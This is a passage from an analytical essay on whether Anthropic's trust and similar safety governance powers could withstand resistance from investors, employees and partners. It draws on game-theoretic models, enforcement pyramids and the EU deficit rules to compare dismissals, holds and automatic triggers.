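Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, discussed a broader problem with Frazier on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). The problem is how to make a commitment to safety last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. An override clause is only part of the answer. Even a trust that nobody could amend would fail if its trustees were never willing to fight, and the founders' extra votes protect the commitment from outside investors only while the founders are willing to give up profit for it. Frazier made a related point to Stokel-Walker,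 calling the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### What an outsider can infer from an empty record

A strong trust, which management fears, and a weak one, which management ignores, can both go years without a public dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong trust has a 90% chance of going three years without one, because management settles disagreements early, and a weak trust has a 95% chance, because it never starts one. After three years without a dispute, an outsider who initially gave the trust a 0.6 chance of being strong would lower that estimate only to 0.59.

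The quiet years are even weaker evidence than this suggests, because the trust's appointees never held a majority of the board before April 2026 and so could not outvote the other directors. They then held a majority for a few weeks, until Kreps resigned, which was hardly long enough for anyone to use the power that Anthropic advertised in 2023.

Aghion and Tirole suggested looking instead at whom decisions benefit. The terms of the share offering are the most useful example so far. The trust elected four directors before the offering, according to loops, but Ortutay reports that it now elects three and needs a committee's consent for the fourth. Under the rules Morley and his co-authors set out, once the trust had gained the right to elect a majority, such a change could be made in two ways: the trustees and stockholders both agreed to it, or a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. A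 private agreement might also have contained the restriction all along. The trustees' consent seems by far the most likely explanation, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with its trustees.

If the trustees did agree, they gave up assured control of the board without visible protest, which is some evidence of weakness. But the trade may have been reasonable. Because their stock doesn't expire and the founders' share does, trustees who trust the present founders more than unknown successors could accept less power now to have more later. The founders also apparently thought the fourth seat worth guarding, which suggests they took the trustees' power seriously, since people don't usually bargain over a right they consider worthless.

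Aghion and Tirole's other test was to look at whose favour people seek. Cuéllar's move from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic is a single case, and there is no sign that it affected anything he did as a trustee. But trustees have no financial stake in the company partly so that they are free to oppose it, and the prospect of a later job there could make them less willing to do so.

### What a first attempt would set in motion

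If the trustees came to believe that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model and that the board would let it, they would first have to agree among themselves. With four seats filled, they could split two to two. They would also need evidence, most of which belongs to the company.

The trustees could then replace the three directors they elect outright. The trust itself chose all three, so the trustees would begin the dispute by explaining why Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan had turned out to be wrong for the job. The new directors would have three of the seven votes, one short of a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

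The seventh director would have the deciding vote. If that person already agreed with the trustees, they would have four votes and could dismiss the chief executive. As Ortutay describes the rules, the trust could not remove the director without the committee, and she mentions no power of the committee to do so alone. If the director sided with the founders, the trustees would lack a majority. If the seat was empty, the founders could keep it empty by refusing consent. A three-to-three vote would not dismiss anyone, and the chief executive would decide ties on other questions if the tie-breaking rule has survived the offering. The choice of a seventh director before a crisis may therefore matter more than anything the trustees do during one.

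Investors would hear about it quickly, because a listed American company must disclose a director's departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must also describe the disagreement. These rules make it harder to repeat the silence that damaged OpenAI's board, but they also leave the trustees little time to prepare their case once they have acted.

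A falling share price wouldn't leave the company short of cash. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, so if investors refused to provide more, the company wouldn't feel the effect for a long time. He also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing. A long halt to the main product would stop much of the income, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while those commitments continued. The pressure would come from contracts with suppliers, not from anybody's votes. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees have at least as much reason to test this.

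The employees could still decide the outcome, as OpenAI's did. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought Anthropic's board probably had less power in practice than its staff and leadership. Public trading removes one motive for a revolt, because employees no longer depend on a single private share sale that a dismissal could wreck. They would still lose money if the share price fell.

If disputed appointments go to an employee vote, staff would have an easier way to resist than threatening to leave. Nobody loses anything by casting a secret ballot, so L, what an employee loses by joining a failed revolt, is zero, and fear of standing alone no longer holds anybody back. The trustees would lose any vote in which most employees preferred the founders' side, even in a dispute that would never have led to a walkout. But if the trustees won, every employee would know that most colleagues had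 backed them, and a later revolt would be much harder to organise.

The first open dispute may be much smaller than this. The trustees could nominate someone the founders don't want for the seventh seat, and the committee could refuse. No model release or job would depend on the result, but outsiders would learn whether the trust can fill a majority of the board when the founders object.

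## How to design a power that survives resistance

Investors, employees and partners can defeat a safety power even when the charter gives its holder every right it needs. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines AI companies that hand control to outsiders with no financial stake, called "alignment stewards". Cash, computing power and star founders can matter as much as board seats in these companies, so Weiss would first ask whom the company could least do without. A designer can make the company less dependent on those people, or choose a form of power that gives them less reason to resist.

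### Investors

Venture capital investors usually pay in stages, and their leverage grows as a young company uses up each payment. Weiss shows that this leverage can sway even a steward who cares only about society. In one case, a product would do 5 units of good if released now and 15 if the company first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases it now. The steward gives in, because 5 is better than the 0 a bankrupt company would produce. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 of good with it, the steward refuses, the company closes, and society loses the 5 units of good. Only someone who put avoiding risk above everything else would refuse in the first case, and Weiss thinks such a person would harm society too. A holder who yields to a funding threat may therefore still have plenty of resolve.

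One remedy is money that investors can't withdraw during a dispute. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share offering and a private sale held alongside it. Before the sale, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares in the sale, which turned half of that conditional money into cash and left $10 billion that Anthropic could still request.

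A company too small to list could ask investors to pay the full amount into an escrow account, which releases it on fixed dates whoever is chief executive. Investors would lose their usual protection against bad management and would want more shares in return. The money can also run out. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, about three and a half times what the offering raised. (Mowshowitz's count of roughly $800 billion presumably includes other computing contracts.)

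Telling investors about the power before they buy is cheaper, but it only slightly reduces their reason to fight a halt. Suppose they see a 10% chance of a halt that would cut the company's value from 100 to 70. They pay 97 at the start, so disclosure costs the company 3%. If the halt comes, they lose 27, compared with 30 if they had not known about the power. Disclosure also makes it hard for them to claim that the company deceived them. OpenAI's investors fought in 2023 despite a clear warning.

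Anthropic's partners hold non-voting stock, which blocks only the legal route to removing whoever holds the safety power. Investors will also pay less for such stock. A charter can also protect directors from lawsuits. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's charter exempts directors from any liability for following its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Weiss thinks this protection adds little, because American courts rarely second-guess a board and start-up investors rarely sue.

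Capping investors' profits looks like a more direct way to weaken their motive, but it doesn't limit the early access to technology or the cloud computing sales that large technology companies often seek when they invest in AI start-ups. Weiss adds that a capped investor has less to gain from long-term success and may therefore oppose safety work that costs money now and whose benefits come later.

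Weiss expects that only celebrated start-ups can impose unusual terms without losing capital or talent. Fried and Reiter predict that few other companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. If they are right, these devices will protect reserved powers almost exclusively at a few famous companies.

### Employees

A dismissal is less likely to provoke a revolt if it doesn't threaten a sale of employees' shares. A private company could have an independent agent run sales on fixed dates each year, with buyers who agree beforehand not to withdraw over a change of chief executive. Buyers would pay less for the shares because they had given up that right. If this fails, it will probably be because of the price, since a guaranteed date is little comfort to employees who think the company is worth much less without its chief executive. Listing the company on a stock exchange wouldn't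 protect the price either.

The holder also needs reasons that it can publish within an hour of acting. Someone should check them against documents beforehand, and at least one witness should be willing to confirm them on the record. Preparing the reasons is risky because anyone consulted may warn the chief executive, and publishing them can lead to a defamation suit. If the evidence is confidential, the holder could show it to a retired judge, who would say publicly whether it supports the published summary. The likely failure is that the executive replies the same day and the staff believe the reply.

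A successor is ready only after seeing the evidence and agreeing in writing to defend the decision to remove the chief executive. Mira Murati became OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023 without making that agreement. If the holder of the power names a successor openly, the chief executive may treat that person as a rival, but naming one secretly requires the successor to deceive a colleague, perhaps for months. Even a committed successor may stop supporting the decision if the staff do.

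Weiss notes that investors often back the founders more than the product and may see little value in a company without them. The lasting remedy is to spread relationships with investors, customers and researchers among several executives. This takes years, and the chief executive controls most of the appointments.

### Partners

A company can negotiate with its partners before a dispute, when they have less reason to hold out for a high price. The periods below are only examples.

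| Contract term | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier must keep providing computing for 12 months after a dismissal or a halted release | A higher price and a longer commitment to one supplier | The supplier honours the contract but refuses any new capacity |
| The partner keeps access to existing models during a halt but has no claim to the new one | The holder can't withdraw an existing model, unless the contract makes an exception for danger | A partner that has built products around the new model demands compensation |
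| The partner may not make group job offers to staff for six months after a dismissal | Employees lose a good outside option | A rival that never signed makes the offer instead |

The hiring term would have mattered most at OpenAI, but it is also the weakest legally. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and American competition authorities can prosecute employers who simply agree not to hire each other's staff. A short restriction tied to a real joint project is easier to defend, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

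Partners increasingly have several roles. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and, according to Zinner, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. A promise to keep supplying equipment would be worth less if Broadcom could respond to a halt by refusing a loan, so the terms should cover every agreement with the same partner. Owning stock also gives a supplier some reason not to seriously harm the company, though a $1 billion stake may be small compared with the payments Broadcom expects.

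No contract with partners can restrain competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such guardians to rush into any profitable project that a company with guardians abandons, perhaps with the help of its former engineers. This gives employees and investors a reasonable argument for resisting a halt, because the halt may cost them money without making anybody safer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow development on its own. A rule that applied to the whole industry would address this problem better than any company's charter could.

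### Smaller steps than dismissal

A regulator whose only sanction is to close a business will rarely dare to use it, and the business knows this. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), therefore recommended an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence only while the business refuses to cooperate. Most cases end near the bottom because the more severe sanctions are available.

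In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found something similar in communities that had managed shared forests, pastures and irrigation for generations. Graduated sanctions were among the features these arrangements had in common. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules might demand a little money or sake, while the village could ostracise a persistent offender. Offenders learned from the small penalty that others were watching, and everyone else was reassured that they weren't alone in obeying. But villagers could see each other's fields, whereas an oversight board that doesn't know what a company is doing can't start with a small penalty.

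A safety committee might escalate from a written question to a demand for more tests, then a 14-day delay, a 60-day hold and finally a request to replace the executive responsible. Escalating slowly gives a challenger time to organise or to finish the disputed act. When the act can't be undone, as with selling a business or publishing a model's weights, the committee has to start with a hold.

A temporary hold gives people less to fight about than a dismissal does, but it may end before anyone has fixed the problem. A holder that keeps renewing it will lose the advantage of a promised end date.

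Because the steps differ in severity, the power could also combine Schelling's advice about precise triggers with Myerson's preference for general principles. A general standard such as "serious doubt about safety" could justify a short hold, which would let the holder respond to unforeseen dangers and do limited harm if the holder is wrong. Dismissal could require a narrow, documented breach, such as concealing a test result from the board.

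Small, routine uses make a power familiar. Schelling observed that a threat is more believable if its maker can divide it into parts and carry out the first ones over minor violations. A company could require the committee's signature for every major release, which would make a release without one an obvious breach. The committee would also learn from regular reviews what normal evidence looks like. The requirement would somewhat delay every major release, including safe ones, and if it failed, it would probably be because signing had become a formality.

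### Outside enforcers and independent assessors

An outside enforcer can act when the holder's directors back down, as the attorneys general can at OpenAI. This oversight limits the company's freedom somewhat and requires some public money. Fried and Reiter warn that such officials may lack the will, means or political influence to act. They also see a conflict of interest at the OpenAI Foundation, because a halt reduces the money its directors can give to causes they favour. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its shares carry no right to dividends.

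Weiss argues that founders will nearly always understand a new technology better than outside directors, even expert ones. A holder that distrusts the founders may therefore block a safe product. Independent assessors with access to the models can narrow this gap and give the holder evidence that doesn't come from the executives it oversees. However, the company has to share its secrets with them, and it can limit what they see or publish unless an agreement guarantees their access.

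Weiss also suggests that professional stewards could serve several start-ups at once, mainly to share costs. Sharing stewards might also strengthen deterrence. In the chain-store model, a director who expected a challenge every twelve years gave the next one a weight of only 0.28, too little to make fighting for a reputation worthwhile. A stewardship firm that oversaw twelve such companies would expect a challenge every year and, at the same discount rate, would give the next one a weight of 0.9, so it would have a strong reason to fight the first. But if the companies paid the firm's fees and could replace it, the firm might seek a reputation for leniency instead.

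Legal scholars disagree about how much corporate structure can achieve. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) argue that companies combining profit with a public mission have the limitations of both businesses and charities but the strengths of neither. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they add that directors who represent the public lack shareholder backing, financial leverage and organisational resources. Levine-Schnur and Ofir propose either making the mission binding, through enforceable terms, independent governance and regulatory oversight, or treating these companies as ordinary businesses and regulating them directly.

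Weiss is less hopeful about binding terms. Delaware law now lets a corporation give shareholders, including stewards, contractual rights over board decisions, but courts have hardly tested how far those rights go. Directors might argue that their duties require them to break such a contract and pay damages, though Weiss doubts a shareholder could force them to. Both analyses support direct regulation where a company depends too much on the resisting groups for any internal power to hold. Levine-Schnur and Ofir's first option looks more promising for narrow powers, since a court can enforce a ban on releasing one model much more easily than it can make staff work for a new chief executive.

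### Binding the holder in advance

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to retreat. A board could do this by publishing the conditions under which it will act, or by giving an outside agent the technical control needed to release a model. Directors could also promise to resign if they reverse a halt without new evidence. Each of these commitments makes it harder for the board to back down, but also harder to correct a mistake.

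An automatic trigger withstands resistance best, because nobody has to find the courage to act. The main objection is that it will often halt safe models. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so almost three quarters of the halts are mistakes. After several mistaken halts, staff may reasonably ignore the next one. Managers who know that a bad result will stop a release also have a reason to weaken or skip the test.

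A trigger can even cause the event it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the rule.

These errors do less damage if the trigger starts only a short hold, which lapses after 14 days unless the holder confirms it. The release is already stopped while the holder decides, which protects against a slow response, but the holder may still lack the resolve to confirm the hold.

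### The EU deficit rules

The European Union tried to solve a similar problem after its sanctions against overspending governments failed in public. Countries using the euro had agreed to keep annual deficits within 3% of GDP. The European Commission could recommend action against a country that exceeded the limit, with fines as the last step. But each step needed a large majority in the Council, where finance ministers vote.

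By 2003 France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit, and in November the Commission asked the Council to move both closer to sanctions. The ministers didn't reach the necessary majority and suspended the proceedings instead. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension but did not make the ministers adopt the next step. In 2005 governments loosened the rules.

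After the euro debt crisis, a 2011 reform reversed the voting rule. If the Commission recommends a sanction against a euro country, the sanction now stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. In a simplified council with 100 votes, where a decision needs 70, a country previously needed 31 votes to escape a sanction and now needs 70.

The first serious test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Each country could be fined up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the Commission could recommend cancelling a fine if the country submitted a reasoned request. It recommended fines of zero for both, and the Council agreed in August. The reform had made it hard for ministers to block a fine, so the decision now depended mainly on the Commission, which still had discretion.

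Cancelling the fines may have been sensible economic policy, even if it showed other governments that the maximum penalty was unlikely. Portugal and Spain had been through years of painful cuts, and a fine would have increased their deficits. Portugal brought its deficit below 3% that year and Spain did so in 2018, although economic growth helped. The EU had still never fined a country for an excessive deficit when, in 2024, it replaced the old maximum penalty with fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until a country acts.

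An AI company could copy the reversed vote by letting an assessor's recommendation to halt a model stand unless two thirds of the board rejected it. The EU's experience suggests that management would then pressure the assessor. The assessor would therefore need secure funding and a duty to publish its reasons whether or not it recommended a halt.

### A dismissal and a hold compared

The staff-revolt model shows how much the form of a power can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company fails if 40% of its staff leave. Its board can dismiss the chief executive or put a 60-day hold on a release. As before, L is what an employee loses by joining a failed revolt, divided by the gain from a successful one. A revolt happens if the share of staff it needs is below 1/(1 + L).

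| | Dismissal | 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each joiner's gain if the revolt succeeds | 100 | 10 |
| Each joiner's loss if it fails | 50 | 50 |
| L | 0.5 | 5 |
| A revolt happens if it needs less than | 67% of staff | 17% of staff |
| Share of staff it needs | 40% | 40% |
| Result | The staff revolt | The hold stands |

The board and the employees are the same in both columns, and the hold succeeds without extra courage from the board. To make the dismissal stand, the board would have to triple the loss from a failed revolt to more than 150, or make the company able to survive losing two thirds of its staff.

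The hold's advantage depends on the staff believing that it will end. If their gain from defeating it grows by 10 for every 60 days they expect it to last, a 180-day hold survives, because they would revolt only if success required less than 37.5% of them to take part. At 240 days that threshold rises to 44%, and they revolt. A board that wants to be able to renew a hold should therefore state a maximum length at the start.

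A job offer from a rival can also defeat the hold. If it cuts what staff lose in a failed revolt from 50 to 5, L falls to 0.5, the same as for the dismissal, and the staff revolt. A less severe power therefore works best when combined with contract terms on hiring. The hold also achieves less than the dismissal, because it can't remove a chief executive who hides evidence from the board, and 60 days may be too short to fix a dangerous model.

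### Repair after a failed use

After a power fails, its holder should first find out why, because the right repair depends on the cause. This is preferably done through an outside inquiry that publishes its findings, since challengers will sooner believe the repair works if they can check it themselves.

| Cause of the failure | Repair | What challengers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of resolve | Replace the people who gave way | The new members' records, and who chose them |
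| Lack of capacity | Secure money, lawyers, a successor and a second supplier | Signed contracts and funds already paid in |
| Lack of legality | Repeat the decision correctly, or have the right rewritten | A court ruling or an amended charter |
| Others did not accept the judgement | Agree with staff and investors on what would justify a use | A published standard that they accepted before any new dispute |

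An outside body, such as a court or a panel of former judges, could make the first appointments so that the winners of the last dispute don't choose the new members. The company would lose some control over who oversees it, and the outside body might choose people who know little about the company's work.

The holder should also move quickly. Levine-Schnur and Ofir argue in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article that reform becomes harder as a company grows, because more investors, partners and employees depend on the existing arrangement. A holder that has lost most of its leverage may have to wait until the company needs something from another party. California and Delaware obtained the written safety powers at OpenAI when the company wanted to restructure, nearly two years after the failed dismissal.

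Then the power has to work again in public. In the earlier example of a holder that can lose even when strong, one failure left only a 0.16 probability that the holder was strong. Another hard dispute was then too risky, and winning an easy one would not have restored deterrence. Winning a dispute of medium difficulty could. Suppose a strong holder would win such a dispute 95% of the time and a weak one 50%. The holder then has a 0.57 chance of winning, and a win raises the probability that it is strong to 0.26. Its chance of winning a later hard dispute becomes 0.38, just above the one third needed to deter the challenger in that example.

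A 60-day hold over a documented test failure might be such a dispute if management openly objected to it. The holder should finish its repairs before trying, because after a second failure the probability that the holder is strong would fall to about 0.02.
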